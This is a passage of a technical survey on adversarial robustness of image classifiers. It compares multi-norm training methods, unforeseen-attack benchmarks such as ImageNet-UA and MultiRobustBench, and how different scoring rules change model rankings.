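Rotation breaks this argument because its effect is not proportional to its size. In the toy model, a rotation swaps the strong feature with one of N − 1 others, and the most damaging swap may be one of the smallest. In their proof, Tramèr and Boneh construct an input with a score of 1.1, scaled so that l_inf noise can lower it by at most 1. The best swap also lowers it by 1, so either attack alone leaves a score of 0.1. But the swap uses only 2/N of the rotation budget. With N = 49, an attacker who makes the swap still has 96% of the noise budget left, which lowers the score to 1.1 − 1 − 0.96 = −0.86.

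They also tested mixed attacks on the networks trained with the max strategy:

| Dataset and types | Union accuracy | Accuracy under mixed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l_inf and l_1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10, l_inf and rotation | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| MNIST, l_inf and rotation | 83.8% | 62.6% |

Tramèr and Boneh interpret the three-point drop for two norms as consistent with the linear result, since networks are roughly linear close to an image. The drop is not quite zero, though, and may come from the extra search or from the network's nonlinear parts. The drops with rotation are much larger.

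Mixing norms can substantially increase a nonlinear classifier's error. Tramèr and Boneh constructed a nonlinear classifier whose union error is at most 35% in the toy model when α = 2, the l_inf budget is 1.5η and the l_1 budget is 3. A mixed attacker can use two thirds of the l_inf budget to move the mean of every weak feature to zero, and one third of the l_1 budget to set the strong feature to zero. The input then doesn't depend on the label, so every classifier has an error of 50%.

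### Chaining six changes: CARBEN

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, went further and combined up to six types on one image: changes of hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, rotation, and l_inf noise. Their project is called CARBEN. The attack applies the changes one after another, each to the result of the previous one:

x′ = A_6(A_5(… A_1(x))).

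Each perturbation type has its own permitted range, and the attacker can use every range in full, so the perturbation set is much larger than if the types shared a budget.

Each change except the noise has a single parameter, such as a rotation angle or a brightness shift. The attack searches for a damaging value by running PGD on this parameter instead of on the pixels.

The order of the changes matters too. If a brightness change adds 0.2 and a contrast change multiplies by 1.5, a pixel value of 0.4 becomes (0.4 + 0.2) × 1.5 = 0.9 with brightness first and 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.2 = 0.8 with contrast first. Six changes have 720 possible orders, so trying all of them on every image would be slow.

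Hsiung and colleagues use gradients to search for a good order in which to apply the changes. A square table of weights has a row for each position in the sequence and a column for each type of change. At each position, the attack temporarily applies a weighted blend of all the changes, so the loss varies smoothly with the weights and the attack can use its gradient to choose which weights to raise. After each update, the attack rescales the table until every row and column sums to 1. A standard matching algorithm then turns the weights into an order. Compared with random orders, the learned orders raised the attack's success rate by an average of 9% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet.

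They also used the attack for training, a method they call generalized adversarial training. On average, their networks were 15% to 22% more accurate than earlier adversarially trained ones against all the changes together, and 30% to 60% more accurate against the color, lighting and rotation changes without noise. Much of this gain is unsurprising, because their networks had trained on the kinds of change in the test and the baselines mostly had not. The results show that training can cover a combination of known types, but they don't show that it protects against new ones.

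Allowing the full budget for every perturbation type at once also makes it less safe to assume that no allowed change alters the true label. A person may easily recognize a bird in an image that is only rotated, only darkened or only noisy, but fail to recognize it when the image is all three and has the wrong colors. Checking each type separately is therefore not enough to justify a composite threat model.

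### Training on three norms at once

The max and average strategies run a separate attack for each norm. Maini and colleagues argue that this wastes information, since each attack searches only its own ball and ignores the rest of the union. Their alternative, multi steepest descent (MSD), builds one perturbation δ and reconsiders the norm at every step:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current perturbation.
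2. For each norm, take the best small step in that norm and project the result onto that norm's ball.
3. Compute the loss for each of the three candidates and keep the one with the highest loss.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

The attack may start by spreading faint noise over the whole image and later move into the l_1 ball if a few large changes do more damage. The final perturbation always lies in one of the three balls, so it stays within their union.

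The table compares the strategies at l_inf, l_2 and l_1 budgets of 0.03, 0.5 and 12 on CIFAR-10, and 0.3, 2 and 10 on MNIST.

| Training | CIFAR-10, l_inf | CIFAR-10, l_2 | CIFAR-10, l_1 | CIFAR-10, union | MNIST, union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% | 42.1% |
| Average | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% | 34.9% |
| MSD | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% | 58.4% |

The max strategy did worst on CIFAR-10, which is odd because it is supposed to minimize the worst-case loss directly. The likely reason is that the l_1 attack used in training was weak. A weak attack's perturbations rarely have the highest loss of the three, so the network seldom trains on them. To get reasonable results on MNIST, Maini and colleagues had to give the max strategy's l_1 attack more restarts and raise the average strategy's l_1 training budget to 12. The max strategy exceeded 40% union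 accuracy in only a tenth of the training configurations they tried, while MSD exceeded 50% in about 40% of them.

MSD's advantage disappeared in a later comparison. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) reports union accuracies that Croce and Hein measured in 2022 with AutoAttack, for the same 18-layer ResNet architecture and nearly the same CIFAR-10 budgets. The max strategy reached 44.0%, MSD 43.9% and the average strategy 40.1%, with a spread of 0.7 to 0.8 points between runs. The max strategy probably improved because of better tuning or stronger training attacks. MSD may be easier to get right, but its earlier 12-point lead over the max strategy on CIFAR-10 does not seem to reflect a basic difference between the two.

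Running a full attack for every norm multiplies the training time. Extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT) is faster because it uses only l_1 or l_inf, chosen at random, for each training step. It leaves out l_2 because the l_2 ball with a budget of 0.5 lies mostly inside the set of mixtures of l_1 and l_inf changes, so a roughly linear network that resists both should also resist l_2. E-AT reached a union accuracy of 42.4% in the same comparison. With an l_2 budget of 1.5, the l_2 ball extends much further outside that set, and E-AT's union accuracy was only 25.5%, compared with 35.6% for the max strategy.

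Jiang and Singh observed that an l_inf-robust network quickly loses this robustness when trained on l_1 perturbations, with a large drop after a single pass through the data. To counter this, their method, RAMP, adds a penalty to the max strategy. For each image that the network classifies correctly under the l_inf attack, the penalty pulls the network's output under the l_1 attack toward its output under the l_inf attack. When training from scratch, RAMP also mixes in some updates from ordinary training to preserve clean accuracy.

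RAMP gained little over the max strategy in that setting. It reached 44.6% with one penalty setting and 44.0% with the one used in its main experiments, compared with 44.0% for the max strategy. Its clean accuracy was slightly higher, at 81.2% and 82.1% respectively, compared with 80.4%.

### The best union accuracies so far

Larger networks and extra data help more. The table gives the main results from 2024 and 2026, all measured with AutoAttack. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10's but span 100 classes.

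| Source | Dataset | Budgets (l_inf, l_2, l_1) | Clean accuracy | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Singh, 2024 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255, 0.5, 12 | 90.6% | 53.3% |
| Jiang and Singh, 2024 | ImageNet | 4/255, 2, 255 | 66.0% | 29.1% |
| Jin and colleagues, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 2/255, 0.5, 12 | 87.1% | 59.9% |
| Jin and colleagues, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255, 1.5, 12 | 74.9% | 37.5% |
| Zhang and Wang, 2026 | CIFAR-100 | 8/255, 0.5, 12 | 58.3% | 18.2% |
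| Zhang and Wang, 2026 | ImageNet-100 | 4/255, 2, 75 | 73.6% | 39.7% |

No two rows share both a dataset and a set of budgets, so the table cannot show whether union accuracy improved between 2024 and 2026. Jiang and Singh got the 53.3% by using RAMP to fine-tune a large network that was already robust to l_inf attacks and had been trained with extra data. That result is about 20 points below the l_inf record of 73.71% at the same l_inf budget, but resisting attacks in three norms accounts for only part of that gap, because the record network is also newer and was trained on a very large set of synthetic images.

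Jin and colleagues built on RAMP by adding a penalty on correlations between the network's weights. For networks trained from scratch, this raised union accuracy from 59.1% to 59.9% at the smaller budgets and from 37.1% to 37.5% at the larger ones. Jiang and Singh had already reached 60.1% at the smaller budgets by fine-tuning an l_inf-robust network of the same architecture, and the plain max strategy reached 60.0% that way. At these budgets, the choice between training from scratch and fine-tuning a robust network seems to matter as much as the method.

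Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, tried to avoid the trade-off by not forcing one set of weights to resist every norm. They used a mixture of experts, a network in which some layers exist in several versions, called experts, and a small router picks one version for each input. To get the experts, they trained one network against l_1 attacks and another against l_inf attacks. They then trained a curve of networks between the two,

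θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ_1 + 2t(1 − t)ω + t²θ_2,

where θ_1 and θ_2 are the weights of the two networks, t runs from 0 to 1, and ω is a set of weights that determines how the curve bends. Different points on the curve are good at different things, so Zhang and Wang took one expert each for clean images, l_1, l_2 and l_inf. With experts in three layers, union accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 18.2%, compared with 15.2% for MSD. Using five layers raised it to 19.5%, and to 42.9% on ImageNet-100.

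A router gives the attacker another target. Tramèr and Boneh had warned that a combination of two classifiers, each robust to one perturbation type, may be robust to neither. Zhang and Wang tested this with an l_inf attack that pushes the router toward the l_1 expert while making that expert fail. Accuracy was 14.6% on CIFAR-100 and 38.2% on ImageNet-100, compared with 19.7% and 42.0% under the ordinary l_inf attack.

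These results cast doubt on the union accuracies. The targeted attack uses only l_inf noise, so if it kept to the same budget and the figures describe the whole model, the true union accuracy is at most 14.6% on CIFAR-100 and 38.2% on ImageNet-100. The CIFAR-100 figure would then be slightly below the 15.2% for MSD, which has no router to attack.

Choosing more specialized experts made the discrepancy worse. Zhang and Wang normally accept only experts whose accuracy in their weakest norm is within 2 points of the best network on the curve. When they relaxed this limit to 10 points, l_inf accuracy on ImageNet-100 rose from 42.0% to 47.5% under the ordinary attack, AutoAttack, but fell from 38.2% to 15.7% under the targeted one. An evaluation with AutoAttack alone would therefore have favored the much weaker model.

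## Perturbations the defender did not prepare for

Training on a union of norm balls protects a network only against the perturbation types in that union. People can recognize a frog through a wet window, in a faded print or a slightly warped mirror, and nobody can list every such change in advance. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that the space of possible perturbations is much larger than most defenses assume and hard to describe mathematically. An attacker can therefore get past a defense by choosing a type it doesn't cover. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, give the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their ads to defeat ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads.

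A perturbation type is unforeseen if the defender did not use it in designing or training the model, so an attack can be unforeseen for one model but not another. New corruption sets test something similar, but in an unforeseen attack, the attacker searches for the most damaging version of each perturbation.

### Attacks without a pixel norm

Many attacks limit something other than how much the pixel values change. The ones below appear in the main benchmarks.

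| Attack | What it may change | What the budget limits |
|---|---|---|
| StAdv | The position of each pixel, with a penalty on uneven movement | How far pixels move |
| Elastic | Pixel positions, through a smoothed warp | The size of the warp before smoothing |
| ReColor | Colors, with neighboring pixels shifting in similar ways | How far colors shift |
| JPEG | The numbers that the JPEG format stores in place of pixels | The l_1 or l_inf size of the change to those numbers |
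| LPIPS | Any pixel | The distance between the two images in a network's internal features |

Even a barely visible warp is large when measured by a pixel norm. LPIPS instead runs the original and altered images through a trained network, often AlexNet, and compares their features. The resulting distance matches human judgments of similarity better than pixel norms do, but it is still an approximation.

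### ImageNet-UA

OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) announced the first version of the ImageNet-UA benchmark and a score, unforeseen attack robustness (UAR). For a given attack type, UAR is a model's total accuracy across several attack strengths, divided by the total for models trained against that attack. The final version, by Kaufmann and colleagues, has 19 attacks, 18 of them new, and a simpler score.

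Each attack is a function A that takes an image x and a list of settings δ and returns a changed image. The perturbation set is

S(x) = {A(x, δ) : ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε}.

Some attacks use a norm to limit the settings of a corruption instead of the changes to pixels. In the snow attack, for example, the settings control the intensity of individual snowflakes, and PGD adjusts them to maximize the model's loss.

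Eight core attacks make up the test. Three are JPEG, elastic and snow. The other five pixelate blocks of the image, overlay noise patterns (Gabor), overlay rings like wood grain, shift the color channels within horizontal bars (glitch), or add colored polygons (kaleidoscope). Developers may use the remaining eleven attacks to tune their defenses, but not the core eight. The score, called UA2, is the average accuracy under the core attacks:

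UA2 = (1/8) · Σ_A (accuracy under attack A at its budget ε_A).

The first version calibrated each attack by doubling its budget until even a network trained against that attack did badly (below 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10). The final version has a low, a medium and a high budget for each attack and uses the medium one for the main score. As with common corruptions, two attacks at the same level, such as medium snow and medium glitch, may not be equally hard.

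Kaufmann and colleagues checked whether people could still recognize the images after the attacks. Four people labeled each image by choosing from several options, and the majority answer was right for 95.4% of the clean images and 91.2% of the attacked ones. Glitch was the exception, at 80.2%, and people marked 16% of its images as too corrupted or ambiguous. Most of the benchmark's attacks therefore seem to preserve the label, but a low score on glitch is harder to interpret.

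The table shows some of the ImageNet results. DINOv2 is a vision transformer that learned from a large collection of images without labels.

| Model | Clean | l_inf, 4/255 (PGD) | UA2 | JPEG | Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.3% | 46.2% |
| ViT, l_inf training at 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 52.6% | 8.1% |
| ConvNeXt-V2, large | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 16.1% |
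| ResNet-50, l_2 training at 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 39.7% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50, l_inf training at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Norm-based training made ResNet-50 more robust to attacks not used in training. But ConvNeXt-V2, a modern convolutional network with no measurable l_inf robustness, did better on those attacks than both robust ResNets. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that norm robustness and unforeseen robustness are correlated but distinct.

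They also recommend l_2 training over l_inf training because it gives a higher UA2 on ResNet-50. This advantage comes entirely from the JPEG attack, so the case for l_2 is weaker than the average suggests. Averaged over the other seven attacks, the l_2 network scores 10.2% and the l_inf network 10.4%. The two kinds of training were also nearly tied on CIFAR-10 with a large set of generated training images, at 51.2% and 51.5%.

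DINOv2's first place is doubtful too. Under l_inf PGD, its accuracy fell only from 16.7% at a budget of 2/255 to 14.4% at 8/255, while the l_inf-trained ResNet-50 fell from 46.8% to 23.9%. Such a flat curve often means the attack is failing. When Kaufmann and colleagues switched to two of the attacks from AutoAttack, DINOv2's accuracy dropped to 0.0% at every budget. The eight core attacks optimize their settings with plain PGD, so a better optimizer might also lower DINOv2's UA2. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that future work compare against AutoAttack.

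Whether an attacker optimizes the settings can change which model a snow benchmark favors. With random settings, a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment classified 60.2% of the images correctly, and the l_2-trained one 43.2%. With optimized settings, accuracy fell to 3.0% for the DeepAugment model and 13.9% for the l_2-trained one. Results with random settings resembled those on ImageNet-C, and results with optimized settings resembled those under norm-bounded attacks.

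Some methods did better than training on a single norm alone. On CIFAR-10, adding PixMix, an image-mixing method, to l_inf training at 4/255 raised UA2 from 37.3% to 45.1% and clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%. The Meta Noise Generator, a method by Madaan and colleagues for resisting l_1, l_2 and l_inf attacks together, reached 51.1%, compared with 39.8% for l_inf training.

### Who knows which attacks

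ImageNet-UA forbids defenders from using the test attacks. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, set out a more general framework that also covers defenders who know some or all of the attacks in advance. Let K be the set of attacks that can occur at test time, where an attack means one type at one strength, such as l_2 noise of size 0.5. The defender's knowledge set, K_learner, contains the attacks that the defender may use to train and select a model. There are three cases:

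- With full knowledge, the two sets are the same. Most research on unions of norm balls assumes this.
- With partial knowledge, the defender knows some of the test attacks but not others.
- With no knowledge, the sets have nothing in common. A defender might prepare for faint noise, for example, and meet an attacker who pastes a patch onto the image.

Dai and colleagues consider partial knowledge the most realistic case for image classification, since an attacker can use published attacks as well as future ones. A defender also has only partial knowledge if an attack is stronger than those used in training, such as l_2 noise of 0.51 when the defender trained on noise up to 0.50.

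### Competitiveness ratios and the stability constant

Union accuracy has a drawback when some attacks are much harder than others. If no model can do better than guessing under one attack, including that attack makes every model's union accuracy poor. Dai and colleagues therefore compare a model's accuracy under each attack with the best achievable accuracy, which they call acc*(P) for an attack P. The average and worst-case competitiveness ratios of a model h are

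CR_avg = 100 × average over P in K of acc(h, P) / acc*(P),

CR_worst = 100 × min over P in K of acc(h, P) / acc*(P).

Nobody knows the best achievable accuracy, so they estimate it by training ResNet-18 networks directly against P and averaging three runs.

The stability constant measures how sharply accuracy changes between attacks of similar difficulty. Let s(P) be the reference network's error under P. The constant is

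SC = max of |acc(h, P_1) − acc(h, P_2)| / |s(P_1) − s(P_2)|,

where P_1 is an attack the defender knew, P_2 is any test attack, and their difficulties differ by at most 3 percentage points. Lower is better.

Here is an invented example, for a model trained only on l_2 noise of size 0.5.

| Attack | Reference accuracy | Model accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_2, 0.5 | 70% | 70% | 100 |
| l_2, 1 | 50% | 40% | 80 |
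| Elastic | 68% | 17% | 25 |

The average ratio is 68.3 and the worst is 25. Only the first and third attacks, with reference errors of 30% and 32%, are close enough in difficulty to count toward the stability constant. The model's accuracy differs by 53 points between them and the reference error by 2, so the constant is 53/2, or 26.5.

The published constants are far larger, up to 5,823. Two accuracies can differ by at most 100 points, so a constant of 5,823 requires two reference errors less than 0.02 points apart, a difference of fewer than two of the 10,000 test images. Retraining the reference networks could easily change such a small gap, so the constant depends heavily on near-ties. Dai and colleagues advise comparing the constant only between models trained against the same attacks. This avoids some unfair comparisons, but the constant still depends on near-ties.

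### The leaderboard's results

The benchmark tests 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine attack types at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks. The types are l_1, l_2, l_inf, StAdv, elastic, ReColor, two JPEG attacks (l_1 and l_inf) and LPIPS. For the three pixel norms, it uses two of AutoAttack's four attacks to save time. The ratios also count unmodified images as an attack. None of the 16 models was trained on all the test attacks, so each has partial or no knowledge of them.

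| Leaderboard | Training | Clean accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 1st | Meta Noise Generator on three norms, extra data | 88.87% | 67.76 |
| Average, 2nd | l_2 noise, one million synthetic images | 91.79% | 65.44 |
| Average, 3rd | Meta Noise Generator on three norms | 81.45% | 63.54 |
| Worst case, 1st | LPIPS attacks, penalty on changes in output | 72.47% | 3.30 |
| Worst case, 2nd | LPIPS attacks | 71.58% | 3.04 |
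| Worst case, 3rd | Random perturbations, no attacks | 72.14% | 2.47 |

Dai and colleagues conclude that average robustness has improved but that every model does worse than random guessing in the worst case. The worst-case claim holds even for the leader, whose ratio is 3.30. The reference accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the leader's accuracy is at most 3.3%, while guessing among ten classes gives 10%. If the reference accuracy were 50%, the leader's would be 1.65%. Dai and colleagues' 2024 position paper describes the leader as having "3.3% robustness". This treats the ratio as an accuracy, which slightly overstates the model's performance.

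However, the worst-case ratio is informative only alongside clean accuracy. A program that answers "frog" for every image would have a worst-case ratio of at least 10 and would easily lead this leaderboard. Dai and colleagues saw a related effect in training, where the worst-case ratio of l_inf-trained networks dropped quickly early on because an untrained network guesses at random and keeps about 10% accuracy under any attack.

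The average ratio has a different weakness, which is that a high ratio on one attack can hide complete failure on another. Ratios can exceed 100 because the reference is a small network, and larger or better trained models can outperform it. An 18-layer ResNet trained on l_inf noise keeps about 50% accuracy at 8/255, and the best model on the RobustBench leaderboard keeps 73.71%, which would give a ratio of roughly 145. That model would still average 73 across two attacks if its ratio on the second were 0. Dai and colleagues chose this reference partly so that the score would reward better architectures.

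Five of the nine types limit an l_p norm, either of the pixel changes or of the JPEG changes, so an average with equal weights probably favors models trained on norm-bounded noise, such as the top three.

### How the strongest budgets affect the worst case

Adding a stronger attack can lower the worst-case ratio but never raise it, so the score depends on the maximum strength in each range. Several of these maximums are far above the usual budgets.

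| Attack | Strongest budget in MultiRobustBench | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|
| l_inf | 0.1 | 0.031 |
| l_2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| l_1 | 30 | 12 |
| StAdv | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| ReColor | 0.1 | 0.06 |

Dai and colleagues call the attacks imperceptible, which is doubtful at the top of the ranges. In a study by Sharif and colleagues, l_inf changes of 0.1 led most people to mislabel images. Dai and colleagues print samples of the perturbed images but report no human study like the one for ImageNet-UA.

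Warps were the hardest attacks to resist. The best average ratio over all strengths was 38.48 for the elastic attack, whose strength goes up to 1, and 50.35 for StAdv. Yet no model's worst ratio is above 3.30, so models probably handle the weak settings and fail at the strong ones. A worst-case ratio near zero shows that every model fails almost completely at some setting, but that setting may be too strong to preserve the label. The website's graphs of accuracy against strength are more useful for checking whether models fail while the label is still preserved.

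The worst-case score also responds differently from the average to changes in training. In separate experiments, training with a million synthetic images raised the average ratio of an LPIPS-trained ResNet-18 to 69.14, above the leaderboard's best, but hardly changed its worst-case ratio. These experiments used weaker norm attacks than the leaderboard does, so the comparison is only rough. Smaller ResNets generally had better ratios than larger ones, which Dai and colleagues attribute to larger networks overfitting to the training attacks. Larger networks usually do better when the test and training attacks are the same.

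Dai and colleagues planned to add new attacks, defenses and datasets. As of December 2025, the MultiRobustBench website still listed only the original nine attack types at 20 strengths and one dataset, CIFAR-10. *Auto-ART* (2026) still describes the benchmark as having 16 models, though it may be repeating the 2023 paper. The leaderboard is best treated as a record of models from around 2023.

### Adapting after a new attack appears

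Even if no model can resist every future attack, a defender can still repair a model after someone discovers a new attack. The 2024 position paper calls this goal continual adaptive robustness and defines it with two error limits and a deadline. When a new attack appears, the model's error over all known attacks, including the new one, must stay below a loose limit. After the deadline, that error must be below a stricter limit.

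The simplest approach is to fine-tune the existing model on the new attack, but this can undo earlier training. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, started with a CIFAR-10 network trained on l_2 noise. The network had 69.7% accuracy under l_2 attacks but only 2.1% under StAdv. Fine-tuning on StAdv raised StAdv accuracy to 54.5% but lowered l_2 accuracy to 45.5%. After further fine-tuning on l_inf noise, StAdv accuracy fell to 11.2%.

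To reduce this forgetting, they add a penalty to the training loss:

R = average over images x of max over x′ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖_2,

where h(x) is the network's list of output scores and S(x) is the perturbation set of the attack in use. They prove that the difference between a model's losses under two attacks is limited by how far each attack can move these scores, plus a term for sampling error. The penalty directly controls only the attack used in training, so the result gives no guarantee for an unforeseen one.

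In practice, adding the penalty to the initial l_2 training raised StAdv accuracy to 48.2% before the network was trained on any StAdv images, while clean accuracy fell only from 91.2% to 89.4%. Fine-tuning on StAdv then lowered l_2 accuracy by 7.6 points, compared with 24.3 points without the penalty.

The next table shows union accuracy after the defender had learned of four attacks in this order: l_2, StAdv, l_inf and ReColor. "Sampled attacks" means that each training step uses one known attack, and harder attacks are more likely to be chosen.

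| Method | Union accuracy | Hours for the last update | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch on all four, max strategy | 37.4% | 61.1 | |
| Fine-tuning, max strategy | 36.0% | 8.5 | 26.8 |
| Fine-tuning, sampled attacks, with penalty | 34.9% | 3.4 | 26.9 |
| Fine-tuning, sampled attacks, no penalty | 29.4% | 2.3 | 15.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the newest attack only | 2.5% | 3.1 | 16.1 |

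The penalty saved no time overall compared with fine-tuning under the max strategy, because it doubled the initial training time. Its union accuracy was also about a point lower. But it makes each later update quicker, which matters if attackers can exploit a weakness until the update is ready. Training from scratch did better on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Dai and colleagues say it remains unclear which approach is best.

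Defenses remain weak against attacks that the defender has not yet learned about. In a test with twelve attack types, the l_2-trained network had a union accuracy of 0.1% without the penalty and 5.9% with a milder version of it. The best result in that comparison was 8.4%, from an l_inf-trained network with a penalty based on random noise, which is still below random guessing.

All these updates require the defender to generate training images with the new attack. The 2024 paper also describes a harder problem, which it calls adversarial resilience, where the defender sees only the perturbed images that arrive and has to work out what kind of attack produced them.

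## Combining attacks and corruptions in one benchmark

A car's vision model has to cope with fog, and someone may also try to fool it. Whoever chooses the model has to weigh both problems and would probably like a single number for comparing candidates. Some benchmarks keep attacks and corruptions on separate leaderboards, others report both results side by side, and a few add the results into a single score.

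### Results kept apart

Croce and colleagues run separate leaderboards for l_inf attacks, l_2 attacks and common corruptions. An attack leaderboard ranks models by robust accuracy at one budget, and a corruption leaderboard ranks them by

corruption accuracy = (1/75) · Σ_c Σ_s A_{c,s},

where A_{c,s} is the accuracy on corruption type c at severity s. Each leaderboard's threat model is meant to match the one that the submitted models were built for. This is fair to the developers, because nobody loses points for failing to resist an attack they never claimed to resist. But someone who reads only the l_inf leaderboard can miss serious weaknesses. Scionis and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that kept 66.5% accuracy under l_inf attacks of 8/255 and only 9.1% under l_1 attacks of size 12.

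*EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives separate measures for each ImageNet model in one report: accuracy under AutoAttack at an l_inf budget of 4/255, mCE on ImageNet-C, and accuracy on six other test sets, including sketches and stylized photographs. It singles out two models as state of the art, an adversarially trained transformer with 47.42% accuracy under AutoAttack and a much larger transformer with an mCE of 31.4%.

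Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026), in *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, tested four small networks on seven sets of medical images, with only 50 training images per class. For each network they report performance on clean images, an average over five corruptions at three severities, and averages over two attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and PGD, at l_inf budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. The datasets use different performance measures, so Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero rank the networks on each dataset and average the ranks:

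mean rank = (1/7) · Σ_d (rank on dataset d).

ZACH-ViT, the study's main network, ranked first on clean images, on corrupted images and under FGSM. Under PGD it came second with a mean rank of 2.29, behind the attention-based network ABMIL (2.00), which had ranked last under FGSM. PGD is normally the stronger attack at the same budget, so the PGD ranking is better evidence about robustness.

Mean ranks don't show how large the differences in performance are. On clean images, ZACH-ViT's mean rank was 1.57 and the runner-up's was 1.71 (11/7 and 12/7), a gap equal to one place on one dataset. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero also report how much of its clean performance each network keeps. ABMIL kept 30% under PGD and ZACH-ViT kept 18%, but ABMIL's clean performance was lower on most datasets. They conclude that no single number fully captures robustness.

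### Averages over attacks

DEEPSEC, a platform that Ling and colleagues published in 2019, was an early attempt to score defenses across many attacks. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021), DEEPSEC included 16 attacks and 13 defenses. It compared the defenses by their average result over the attacks.

Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, showed that if a defense scores 60% on such an average, an attacker who picks a norm at random (l_inf with a probability of 50%, l_2 with 45% and l_0 with 5%) and then a random attack for that norm will fail 60% of the time. No attacker would do this rather than use whatever works best, so only the most effective attack on each defense matters. Averaging also made the ranking misleading. DEEPSEC's highest average on CIFAR-10 went to NAT, a defense that other researchers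 had already found to be less accurate than Mądry and colleagues' network in every norm.

Besides the averaging problem, DEEPSEC computed its attacks on an undefended model and replayed the same images against every defense, so it never tested a defense against an attack designed for it. It used l_inf budgets of up to 0.6, more than enough to turn any image gray. It also gave no error bars, although when Carlini ran its FGSM attack 16 times, the success rate had a mean of 32.7% and a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* repeats several of these criticisms.

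Averaging results makes sense for corruptions, because nobody chooses them to make the model fail. Attackers do choose their attacks for that purpose, so a benchmark that averages attacks and corruptions together combines a sensible average with a misleading one.

Some recent benchmarks do this anyway. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RESBev*, tested systems that turn the images from a car's six cameras into a map seen from above. They measure the overlap between predicted and actual vehicle areas as a share of the combined area (intersection over union, or IoU). The overall score is a plain mean over five disturbances, each already averaged over three severities:

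overall score = (IoU_1 + IoU_2 + IoU_3 + IoU_4 + IoU_5) / 5.

The five disturbances in one of their tables are two attacks (FGSM and PGD), fog, excessive brightness and lost frames. Those in another are one attack, snow, a camera failure, noise and darkness. Attacks therefore have a weight of 40% in the first table and 20% in the second.

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, built a tool called AURORA for models that classify rows of a table, such as records of network traffic. It covers only attacks, but it combines three measures into one score:

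score = 100 − (T + M + D) / 3.

T is the percentage of targeted attacks that reach the chosen label, M is the percentage of predictions that change, and D is the accuracy lost as a percentage of clean accuracy. AURORA reduces T and M when an attack produces implausible rows.

The tool reports this score in two versions. For a network intrusion detector, averaging over all attack methods gave 65, which AURORA labels "robust". Using only the most effective method for each goal gave 13, or "not robust". Silva and colleagues recommend the second version for high-risk uses, and Carlini's argument supports using it whenever there is a real attacker.

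### Four networks, five scoring rules

The example below shows how much the scoring rule matters. It uses AutoAttack results from Scionis and colleagues for four CIFAR-10 networks, with budgets of 12 for l_1, 0.5 for l_2 and 8/255 for l_inf. The corruption accuracies are hypothetical.

| Norm used in training | l_1 | l_2 | l_inf | Corruptions (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_inf | 9.1% | 64.2% | 66.5% | 82% |
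| l_1 | 52.0% | 62.2% | 35.5% | 76% |
| l_2 | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.1% | 81% |
| All three | 41.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% | 74% |

The next table shows the same networks' scores under five rules. The third rule counts each of the 75 combinations of corruption type and severity, and each norm, as a separate result.

| Rule | l_inf network | l_1 network | l_2 network | Three-norm network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
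| Mean of the three attack results | 46.6 | 49.9 | **54.8** | 45.2 |
| Lowest result | 9.1 | 35.5 | **43.1** | 35.5 |
| Mean of 75 corruption results and 3 attack results | **80.6** | 75.0 | 80.0 | 72.9 |
| Half corruptions, half attacks | 64.3 | 63.0 | **67.9** | 59.6 |
| Four equal parts | 55.5 | 56.4 | **61.3** | 52.4 |

The l_inf network ranks first, second, third or last, depending on the aggregation rule. Even without the hypothetical column, it ranks above the three-norm network by the mean and below it by the minimum.

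It comes first when all 78 results count equally. The three attack results then make up only 3.8% of the score, so one extra point of average corruption accuracy offsets a loss of 25 points in every norm. This happens because ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C each have 75 parts and an attack benchmark has only a few, even if nobody decided that attacks are unimportant.

The minimum has the opposite problem. Accuracy under attack is usually far below average accuracy on corrupted images, so corruption accuracy has no effect on the result. The l_1 network's corruption accuracy could fall from 76% to 36% without changing its score. The minimum is even less useful for ordinary networks, because AutoAttack reduces nearly all of them to about 0% accuracy, so they tie.

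The lowest result is also only an upper limit on union accuracy, because different norms may break different images.

### A point is not worth the same everywhere

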